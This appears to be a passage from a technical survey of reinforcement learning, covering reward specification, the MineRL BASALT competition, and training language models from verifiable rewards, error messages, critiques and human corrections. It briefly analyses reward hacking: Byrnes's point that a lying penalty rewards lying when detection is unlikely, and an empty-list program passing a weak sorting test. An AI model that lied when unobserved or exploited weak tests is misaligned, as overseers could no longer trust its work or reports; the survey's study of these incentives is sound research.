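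Attitudes to risk can also break the fifth condition. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second strategy scores higher, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it.

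The number of possible states grows quickly as an agent remembers more of its past. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, remembering the last move turns 100 states into 400, and remembering the last ten turns them into about 105 million. An agent that stores a separate value for each state would struggle to visit them all. A neural network can share what it learns between similar histories, but it has to learn which parts of the past matter. If the reward depends on a part of the past that the agent can't see, the same action in what appears to be the same situation will earn different rewards.

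Bowling and colleagues also exclude some preferences from the start. In an example from Abel and colleagues, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so Bowling and colleagues count them as equally good. A designer who cares how a robot would behave in a fire could reasonably object, but the reward can't reflect that preference unless training includes fires.

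The formal limits are fairly narrow, because a reward with enough memory can express any preferences that satisfy the four classical conditions. But the theorems assume that Alice already knows her preferences over every possible history, and for most open-ended tasks nobody comes close to knowing this.

### Tasks without a reward function

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition built around this difficulty. The competition used Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape made of blocks, gather materials and build whatever they like. The organizers chose four tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. Each task came with a short English description and recordings of people doing it.

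One reason for using Minecraft is that many standard test games already steer an agent toward the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even an agent driven only by curiosity tends to reach a high score. Minecraft allows so many activities that a player can learn little from surviving about whether it should be building a house or looking for a cave.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reproduce the instructions from the 2022 competition:

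- Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the attempt inside it.
- Build a beautiful waterfall, then find a good viewpoint and "take a scenic picture" by ending the attempt there.
- Build an animal pen beside a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village.
- Build a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, and give a short tour of it.

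Parts of these tasks are easy to check, such as counting the animals in a pen, which a program could do. It is much less clear how to write a test for "beautiful" or "in the style of the village". The organisers also said they preferred slight deviations from the existing houses to exact copies.

The organisers used human judges instead. A judge read the task, watched videos of two agents attempting it in the same world, and chose the better one or declared a draw. The organisers turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games. In 2022, 65 judges made 3,049 usable comparisons, which took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. They declared a draw in 28% of the cave comparisons and 44% of the pen and house comparisons.

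Although this avoids having to define success, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that such scores have meaning only relative to the other agents in the comparison, which makes them hard to compare across years. Rerunning the 2021 evaluation might also have changed the order of the top three.

### What the winning entries did

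In both years the winning team combined imitation with hand-written code. The 2021 winner, KAIROS, trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things such as caves, water and animals. A second network, trained on the human recordings, steered the agent, and hand-written rules determined when it moved to the next subtask. The runner-up, Obsidian, relied on imitation alone.

The third team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward. It had no time to collect human judgements, so it generated them by rule, ranking clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. The team left it out of the final entry after training on it produced no visible improvement, probably because a model can distinguish a person from a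 clumsy agent without learning what makes a waterfall good.

In 2022 the teams could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around and explore in Minecraft. The winning team, GoUp, used VPT for walking, image recognition for finding animals and flat ground, and scripts for most of the building, including putting up a house pillar by pillar and wall by wall. UniTeam, which came second, searched recordings of human play for the moment most like the current one and copied what the person did next.

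Both teams still finished far behind the two human players in the scores that Milani and colleagues report, where higher is better:

| 2022 entry | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human player | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Other human player | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
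| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's lead was largest on the waterfall and house tasks. Its members could script one acceptable way to build a house, even though nobody had written down what makes a house good. A reward function would have needed that definition, because it has to score every outcome the agent might produce.

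The teams that did most to learn a reward from human preferences fared worse. KAIROS, which returned with a new method, averaged −0.36 and KABasalt averaged −0.38, both slightly below the baseline. This is weak evidence against learned rewards, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on a single older graphics processor, shared between all four tasks. KABasalt also spent much of its effort making incompatible software work together.

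A perfect reward function alone would not have closed the gap between the VPT agents and human players. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that the agents remembered only a short stretch of recent video, which hindered longer plans such as building a house.

### Comparable tasks since then

Later in 2023, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues released the recordings and judgements as a permanent benchmark in *BEDD*. They suggest rough measures of progress, such as counting movement key presses to estimate distance travelled and right-clicks to estimate blocks placed. But they warn against training on these counts, since an agent could raise them just by clicking a lot.

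Much of the more recent work replaces the vague part of the task with something a program can check. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) uses the 2022 BASALT worlds but counts a waterfall as a success, beautiful or not, if the agent places the water and ends the attempt with the waterfall in view. Even this simple test needed an exception for agents that appeared to end the attempt almost as soon as it began.

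*MC-EvoBench* (2026) defines 80 Minecraft tasks with exact success rules. One task is to build a lit shelter, which passes if the nearby blocks and lighting meet set conditions. Those conditions do not include a village style. In *VoyagerVision* (2025), a language-model critic judges whether an agent has built a pole, a wall, stairs, a portal or a pyramid, and people check its verdicts.

Agents do fairly well when success is clearly defined, as in Minecraft crafting tasks where the agent must obtain a particular item. *MineEvolve* (2026) compares several earlier systems on such tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying language model, four of them succeeded on 61% to 76% of the easier tasks, which involve wood, stone and gold. These results show progress in playing Minecraft, but they don't show whether BASALT's judges would now rate an agent as highly as a person.

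### Is reward enough?

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded for satisfying its hunger has to recognise nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. On this view, designers don't need a separate objective for perception, memory or social skill, because a rich environment makes all of them useful for getting food.

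Even if this is right, it doesn't show which reward will produce the behaviour a designer wants. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, makes a related point about Go, where the reward looks simple: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The usual rules leave a few rare endings unclear, so researchers first had to adopt a version that always gives a computable result. Mathewson observes that people don't program the world as they program games. He expects rewards to keep coming from people, and wants better ways to turn their judgements into training signals.

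In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues accept a large role for reward but object to making it a single number. They argue for agents that track several objectives separately. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives and that methods for multiple objectives are solutions to special cases.

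Weighted combinations miss some reasonable choices. Suppose a cleaning robot can work in three ways, which score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4 for thoroughness and safety respectively. Most people would want the balanced one. With a weight of w on thoroughness and 1 − w on safety, it always scores 4, while the others score 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of those is 5 or more, so the balanced way is never chosen. Judging each job by the lower of its two scores would select it, but the robot would then have to keep running totals of both scores for the whole job.

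Bowling and colleagues reply that such goals may violate the classical conditions on rational preference. For example, a taxi might have to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10, plan B earns 8 and uses 12, and plan C earns 0 and uses 4. B exceeds the limit, so A is preferred to B. But if a coin flip decides each day between the chosen plan and C, mixing A with C earns 2.5 and uses 7 on average, while mixing B with C earns 4 and uses 8. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is now preferred. This violates independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change which is preferred. One can conclude that the taxi's goal is irrational or that independence is too strict for goals with limits. The mathematics is consistent with either conclusion, and people often set budgets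 like this.

Keeping separate scores for the two objectives also lets an agent adjust its priorities without relearning the task if a user decides that safety has become more important.

In *The Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measured consequences instead of human opinions about an agent's actions. An agent that helps someone get fit could use heart rate, sleep and step counts, and one that teaches Spanish could use exam results. A neural network would combine the measurements into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination over time. The designer would not have to get everything right in advance, because people could correct a bad reward after seeing its effects.

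Correcting a reward depends on its designers seeing the effects in time. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objects that a penalty for lying applies only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an undetected lie earns a reward of 1 and a detected lie brings a penalty of 10. Lying then increases the agent's reward on average whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 11. More frequent checks would remove the incentive, unless the agent can tell when a check is coming. Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the combination of rewards will help if every available setting leads to bad behaviour.

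Byrnes's earlier essay *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) makes a different argument, using the example of a young songbird that has to learn to sing and also decide whether to practise or look for food. If good songs are rewarded, a poor singer gets little out of practising and leaves to forage when it most needs to practise. If bad songs are rewarded, the bird practises but learns to sing badly. Rewarding improvement gives slow learners little reason to continue. Byrnes proposes training different parts of the brain with different signals, using song quality for control of the voice and another reward for the decision to practise.

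The policy that maximises a bird's number of offspring would include both practice and good singing, so a defender of a single reward could propose offspring as that reward. But the reward would arrive months after the practice, and far too rarely for a bird to learn from it. The example therefore shows a limit on what an agent can learn from one number, but does not settle whether one number could define the goal.

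Byrnes has since called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He argues that textbooks spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and hundreds of pages on how to maximise it. He suggests studying human social instincts, in which just imagining a friend's approval can be rewarding. An artificial version of these instincts would have to base the reward on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does, which would require a reliable way to read its thoughts. Byrnes also acknowledges that a reward function that makes a powerful agent care about people may not exist.

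## Learning from failed attempts through scores, error messages and critiques

Specifying success is easier when a program can check the finished result, as it often can in mathematics and programming. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run unit tests on code. A reward from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. It is usually sparse, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so it gives little information about a long attempt. The methods in this section differ mainly in what other information they extract from a failed attempt.

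All of them work with language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an attempt is one complete answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the usual way to train a language model on verifiable rewards. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and the advantage of each attempt is its score minus the group's average.

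Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average, 0.25, from each score gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failed attempts less likely. GRPO uses the group average instead of a value estimate, so it does not need a second network to predict values. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns these advantages into about 1.73 and −0.58.

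If all four attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from them. This is common on hard problems. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will still fail all eight about 92% of the time. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these problems are at the edge of the model's ability, where extra guidance would be most useful.

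A mixed group also gives only coarse information. If a 2,000-token solution fails because of one wrong sign, all 2,000 tokens get the same −0.25, including the correct reasoning before the mistake. Good steps also appear in successful attempts, so these errors in credit average out, but only over many attempts. Working out which actions are responsible for a result is called credit assignment.

### Training only on wrong answers

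GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail, because it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, skipped this subtraction. They scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers −1, then trained some models only on the correct answers and others only on the wrong ones. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

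Training on wrong answers directly lowers the probability of what the model wrote. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, whatever the written token loses goes to the alternatives. Suppose the model gives "plus" a probability of 0.6, "minus" 0.3 and "times" 0.1, writes "plus", and gets the problem wrong. The update acts on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

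- The score of "plus" falls in proportion to 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.
- The score of "minus" rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
- The score of "times" rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. The most likely alternative gains the most probability. If the model had written "minus" and received a reward, the other two tokens would have lost probability, even if one of them began another correct solution.

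Two other features limit the damage from punishing whole answers. A token's probability barely changes if it is already 0.99, because 0.99 × 0.01 is about 0.01, so the model keeps the ordinary grammar that appears in both right and wrong answers. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues measured the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of tries. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including a test on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

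| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO on MATH when the model had one try per problem, and it did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve in 256 tries. Training on correct answers alone did reduce that number, because the model concentrated on a few solutions that had already worked. The AIME differences are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, and the highest and lowest scores in the last column are four problems apart.

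The method depends on the model already giving the right alternative a reasonable probability. In the example above, a correct token that started at 0.001 would have gained almost nothing, so Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as refining existing knowledge. They tested mainly Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning. Performance declined noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they used the mixed version in the last row of the table.

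Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions influenced a model more than other negative examples did. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

A wrong answer can also contain a lot of good work. In an experiment from *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a model improved substantially by imitating long solutions that ended in a wrong answer, although it finished 5–10% behind a model that imitated correct ones. Many of the failed solutions included useful reasoning, such as reconsidering an earlier step or trying another approach. Scoring the whole answer −1 penalizes that reasoning along with the mistake.

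### Turning an error message into advantages

A crashed program usually returns an error message as well as a score of zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses this information to decide which tokens to change.

It works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, as in GRPO.
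2. The environment runs each attempt and returns its output, such as an error message or a failed test. If another attempt in the group succeeded, SDPO can add that solution to the feedback.
3. The same model receives the problem together with the feedback, and recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.
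5. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here one model plays both roles, and Hübotter and colleagues call it the self-teacher when it has the feedback.

Suppose the model starts a line of code with "return", which had a probability of 0.6, and the line then divides by zero. With the error message in the input, the probability of "return" falls to 0.2, so the token's advantage is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.10. The probability of "if", which could begin a check for zero, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so its advantage is ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61. A token whose probability doesn't change has an advantage of 0.

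SDPO calculates these advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can raise the probability of a token that the model did not write. GRPO gives the whole attempt a single advantage. SDPO therefore turns an error message into something close to what the opening section calls instructive feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B was asked for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote a range that ended at n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Although the feedback contained no corrected code, the probabilities changed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range. A group of four failures can therefore produce an update, provided the feedback is informative.

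Recalculating probabilities is much faster than writing new text, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Keeping training stable is harder, because the self-teacher shares the student's network and the target therefore moves as training proceeds. When the self-teacher used the latest weights directly, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy in one comparison was 36.1%. Keeping the self-teacher close to the original model raised this to 50.6%. The method also blocks updates through the self-teacher, since otherwise the model could close the gap between student and self-teacher by learning to ignore the feedback.

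### Where SDPO's gains come from

The main test used 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The model trained on the same problems it was scored on. Its training feedback came from a random half of each problem's tests, while the final score used all of them. The result therefore measures how well SDPO learned these problems. A later section covers its failures on unfamiliar ones.

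SDPO uses more information than GRPO and, unlike GRPO, assigns a separate advantage to each token. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt had the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the extra information helps by itself. Using separate advantages for each token improved the result further.

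Error messages were only part of that information. After 60 training steps, a model that learned from environment output alone reached 39.9%, compared with 42.6% for one that learned only from its own successful solutions and 48.3% for one that used both. Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's input lowered the combined result to 44.5%, because the self-teacher became more likely to repeat the attempt.

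Successful solutions also let SDPO work where the environment returns only a score. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on science questions and on choosing the right call to a software tool. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Most of the difference comes from chemistry, where one of the models, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten combinations of model and subject, but without chemistry the averages are almost equal, about 67.4% and 67.1%.

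The answers also became more than three times shorter on average. On one chemistry question, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and got the wrong answer.

SDPO needs a model that can make good use of feedback. In the Qwen3 family, its lead over GRPO was slight for the smaller models and grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model. Hübotter and colleagues also warn that uninformative or misleading feedback may prevent the model from learning.

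The clearest advantage over a plain score appears before the first success. In another experiment, the team trained Qwen3-8B on one hard programming problem at a time until it found a solution. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a running conversation that showed the model its earlier feedback.

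On most of the hard problems, the self-teacher could not write a correct solution at the start, even when given the feedback. Its changes to individual tokens still improved the next attempts. However, the sample is small and includes only problems that at least one method could solve.

### Learning from a revised attempt

An alternative is to have the model use the feedback to write a better answer, and then train it on that answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, using critiques that are available only during training. Users usually want a good first answer, without having to explain what was wrong with a bad one.

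Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange of answer, critique and revision made the model better at revising but hardly improved its first answers. Song and colleagues therefore train the model to produce the revised answer from the original question alone.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the model learns from successful revisions. Suppose the first attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and after the critiques all four revisions score 1. If the method subtracts the average score of the revisions, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing, even though the critiques worked. Song and colleagues subtract the average score of the first attempts instead, so each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The advantages of successful revisions fall to 0 only when the first attempts are already correct.

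Another difficulty is that the model wrote the revisions with the critique in its input. An exact correction would weight each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A few revisions with unusually large weights can then dominate the training. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving out the correction and accepting some bias.

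Their other method trains the model to predict the critique itself. This lets the model learn from a failed attempt even if the revision also fails. Once trained, the model can critique and revise its own answers without outside help.

Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Creative writing is the closest of the three to an open-ended task, since no automatic test can determine whether a story is good.

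Performance also depends on which revisions the model learns from, and how. Song and colleagues found that imitating only the successful revisions worked less well than their full method, which also learns from the unsuccessful ones. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming test, imitating the self-teacher's successful answers reached 42.7%, compared with 48.8% for SDPO, which corrects the model's own attempts.

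### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that a critique built around the model's own reasoning worked better as feedback than a complete correct solution, even though the solution contains more information than a short critique.

One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with self-distillation and varied only what the self-teacher received. In one condition, it received a reference solution. In the other, it received a critique from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which compared the attempt with the reference solution. The critique copied the attempt's correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with a right one and continued from there in the same style. A third group of models trained with GRPO.

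On average, the models trained on critiques answered 35.83% of test questions correctly, compared with 30.56% for those trained on reference solutions and 19.72% for those trained with GRPO.

The token advantages suggest that this happens because a reference solution may use different notation or take a different route, which lowers the probability of the model's own wording even at correct steps. With a reference solution, almost every token in an attempt that reached the correct answer got a negative advantage. The critique left the correct steps in place, and the large negative values clustered around the mistake.

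The way the critique was written made a big difference. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" without copying the step, the advantages of correct tokens turned negative again. When the critic quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the self-teacher tended to reproduce the quoted mistake, and the advantages were mostly positive. Kara and Ersoy suspect the cause is a known copying mechanism in language models, which makes them likely to continue a phrase as it continued earlier in the text.

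The evidence is fairly thin for such precise numbers. The test had 30 problems with 12 answers each, so 5.27 points is 19 answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also report each method's best result from several stages of training, chosen on those same 30 problems. The lead over GRPO is large enough that choosing the best results probably doesn't explain all of it, but GRPO didn't have the reference solutions or a critic almost 20 times the size of the model being trained.

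### Finding the mistake is a task in itself

Maniparambil and colleagues (October 2026) looked at the same question more directly. They collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, had other models mark the mistakes, and measured whether a self-teacher's probabilities changed more at the first mistake than elsewhere in the same attempt.

Self-teachers given a reference solution barely reacted at the point where an attempt went wrong. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B's score for reacting at the mistake was −0.17 with a reference solution and 0.75 with a critique from GPT-5.2. A score of 0 means no special reaction, and the units are the normal variation within the attempt. The reference solution also did not help the self-teacher tell correct attempts from wrong ones, as all 12 comparisons within the same problem were consistent with chance.

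Their explanation is that finding a mistake requires comparing the attempt with the solution step by step. A model can do this when it writes a critique, but nothing prompts it to do so when it only calculates probabilities for existing text.

Quoting the faulty sentence in a critique made the self-teacher react in the right place, while the critique's explanation did the most to lower the probability of the mistaken text. With the full critique, the self-teacher's most likely next token after a mistake in a logic puzzle was a word such as "Wait" or "But" 23.9% of the time. With the reference solution, the rate was 4.9%, the same as after correct sentences.

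An error message with a line number narrows this search, which fits SDPO's results on code. SDPO's success with correct solutions is harder to explain. One possible reason is that the model produced those solutions itself, so they may resemble its failed attempts more closely than an outside reference solution does.

Stronger models write better critiques. GPT-5.2 identified a passage within five sentences of a marked mistake in 57% to 67% of wrong attempts, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20% of its own wrong attempts. Weak critiques may still be useful for training. In a run with 320 logic puzzles, critiquing its own work gave a 7-billion-parameter model most of the improvement that GPT-5.2's critiques gave it.

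Critiques also helped on problems where every attempt had failed. In a pilot with four logic puzzles that a model never solved by repeated sampling, training with critiques solved two that GRPO never solved. But all the critics in these experiments had the reference solution, so the results show that critiques are a good way to pass on what a solution contains, but not how well a model could correct itself without a reference solution.

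### Changing the prompt instead of the model

The methods described so far store what a model learns in its weights, but a model can also keep its lessons as text. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model writes a short reflection on a failed attempt and receives it as part of the input for the next attempt.

A model can keep only a limited amount of feedback in its context window. In SDPO's tests on hard programming problems, the running conversation filled that window after roughly 840 to 1,000 attempts on average, and the system then had to discard the oldest feedback.

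*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses reflection to write instructions that carry over to other problems of the same kind. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training examples. It records the model's reasoning, its score and any text from the evaluation, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements. A language model reads these records and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt only if it scores higher than the old one on the same examples, and then tests it on a larger set.

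GEPA may build on a prompt even when another has a higher average score. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three problems and prompt B solves only the third. GEPA may still develop B because it contains a lesson that A lacks. This makes the search less likely to get stuck on one early success.

One prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching twice, began as a single sentence asking for a search query. The revised version was about a page long and explained that the second search should look for what the first had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

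Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, so in the best case GEPA needed fewer than 700. GEPA can learn more from each attempt because the model that rewrites the prompt can already interpret compiler errors. People can also read the resulting prompt and check whether the lesson makes sense, which is much harder with a change to millions of weights. However, a prompt can only direct abilities that the model already has.

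### What the feedback leaves unspecified

One objection to all these methods is that a person still had to write the test that produces the error message. Problem setters wrote the LiveCodeBench tests, Kara and Ersoy's critic worked from a reference solution, and GEPA accepts a new prompt only if it improves a metric that somebody supplied.

Rich feedback shows where an attempt went wrong according to some criterion, but it does not supply the criterion. Suppose the tests for a sorting program check only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass, and no error message will appear. SDPO may then treat the empty list as a correct solution and use it to "correct" another attempt that sorted the numbers properly but crashed on one input. (A later section covers how agents exploit tests.)

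The objection is correct, but feedback saves more work than one would think from the objection alone. Hand-written rewards guide the agent with dense terms, which reward intermediate steps, and those terms caused many of the failures described earlier. With rich feedback, the error message guides the agent, so the test only has to recognise success. Such a test is usually much easier to write than a reward for every step.

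Unlike potential-based shaping, this guidance is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. SDPO moves the model towards the answers it would be more likely to give after reading the feedback, which Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge is a biased guide to the reward. A misleading message can therefore move the model away from a solution that would have passed.

A briefing or a story may have no test, so the critic has to decide what counts as good as well as find the faults. Song and colleagues' results on creative writing suggest that critiques can help with such tasks, while Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO would. The outcome depends on the critic's taste, so a critic biased towards ornate prose will mark plain sentences as faults, and precise feedback will train the agent to remove them more efficiently.

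## Learning from human corrections during a task

The critiques in the previous section come after an attempt ends. A person can also correct an agent while it acts, by naming the right action, signalling approval or taking over the controls. Most research on these corrections comes from robotics, where attempts are slow and a person can often correct a robot arm's movements even if they can't write a reward function for the task.

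### Why copying an expert fails on long tasks

The simplest way to use human skill is to record demonstrations and train a policy to copy them. As with the car in the opening section, one small error can take the policy to a state the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how quickly such errors can compound. Say a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own recordings. Then

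extra cost compared with the expert ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. The policy makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. In the worst case, they all happen on the first step, so one run in ten goes wrong immediately and receives a penalty of 1 on each of its 100 steps, an average of 10 per run across all runs. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

The bound is lower for a policy that makes few errors in the states it reaches itself:

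extra cost compared with the expert ≤ uεT

Here ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back onto the road almost at once, u is about 1 and the bound is 0.1. If the road runs along a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. Using the same ε in both formulas also makes the second bound look slightly better than it should, because a policy that has to cope with its own mistakes meets a wider range of states and may have a higher error rate.

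Ross and colleagues' algorithm for training such a policy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task. The expert can share control in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't waste time in states that a better one would never reach.
3. The expert gives the right action for each state visited.
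4. A new policy learns from these examples together with all the earlier ones.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the designers keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

Ross and colleagues proved that at least one of these policies meets the lower bound, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T, given enough data per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. DAgger also outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

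DAgger needs no reward function because the expert's choice of action is the standard, but this also means that the policy learns only to match the expert. The expert must also label every state, which is laborious. In a variant called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the policy and takes control only when it performs badly, and the policy learns to copy what the person did.

### Two ways to read praise

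Some trainers cannot demonstrate a task but can press a button to show approval or disapproval. What the agent should learn from these presses is not obvious. If it treats each press as an ordinary reward to accumulate, it can learn to step back and forth for repeated approval, like the shuttling robot in the corridor.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids such loops by looking only one step ahead. It learns to predict the signal the person would give for each action in each state, and chooses the action with the highest predicted signal. The signal is still a kind of reward, and its value for each action stays fixed however well the agent currently performs.

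In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the slow route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the slow route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

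People therefore judged the same step partly by what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an advantage, because both depend on how an action compares with the agent's usual behaviour. However, an action the dog always takes has an advantage of 0, but participants gave the consistently slow dog clearly negative scores, which suggests they also compared it with the behaviour they wanted.

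Their algorithm, COACH, uses the person's signal in place of the advantage in a policy update. One of their robot tests shows how this differs from TAMER. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. After training with each object separately, a robot using TAMER correctly stayed still when it saw both. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward.

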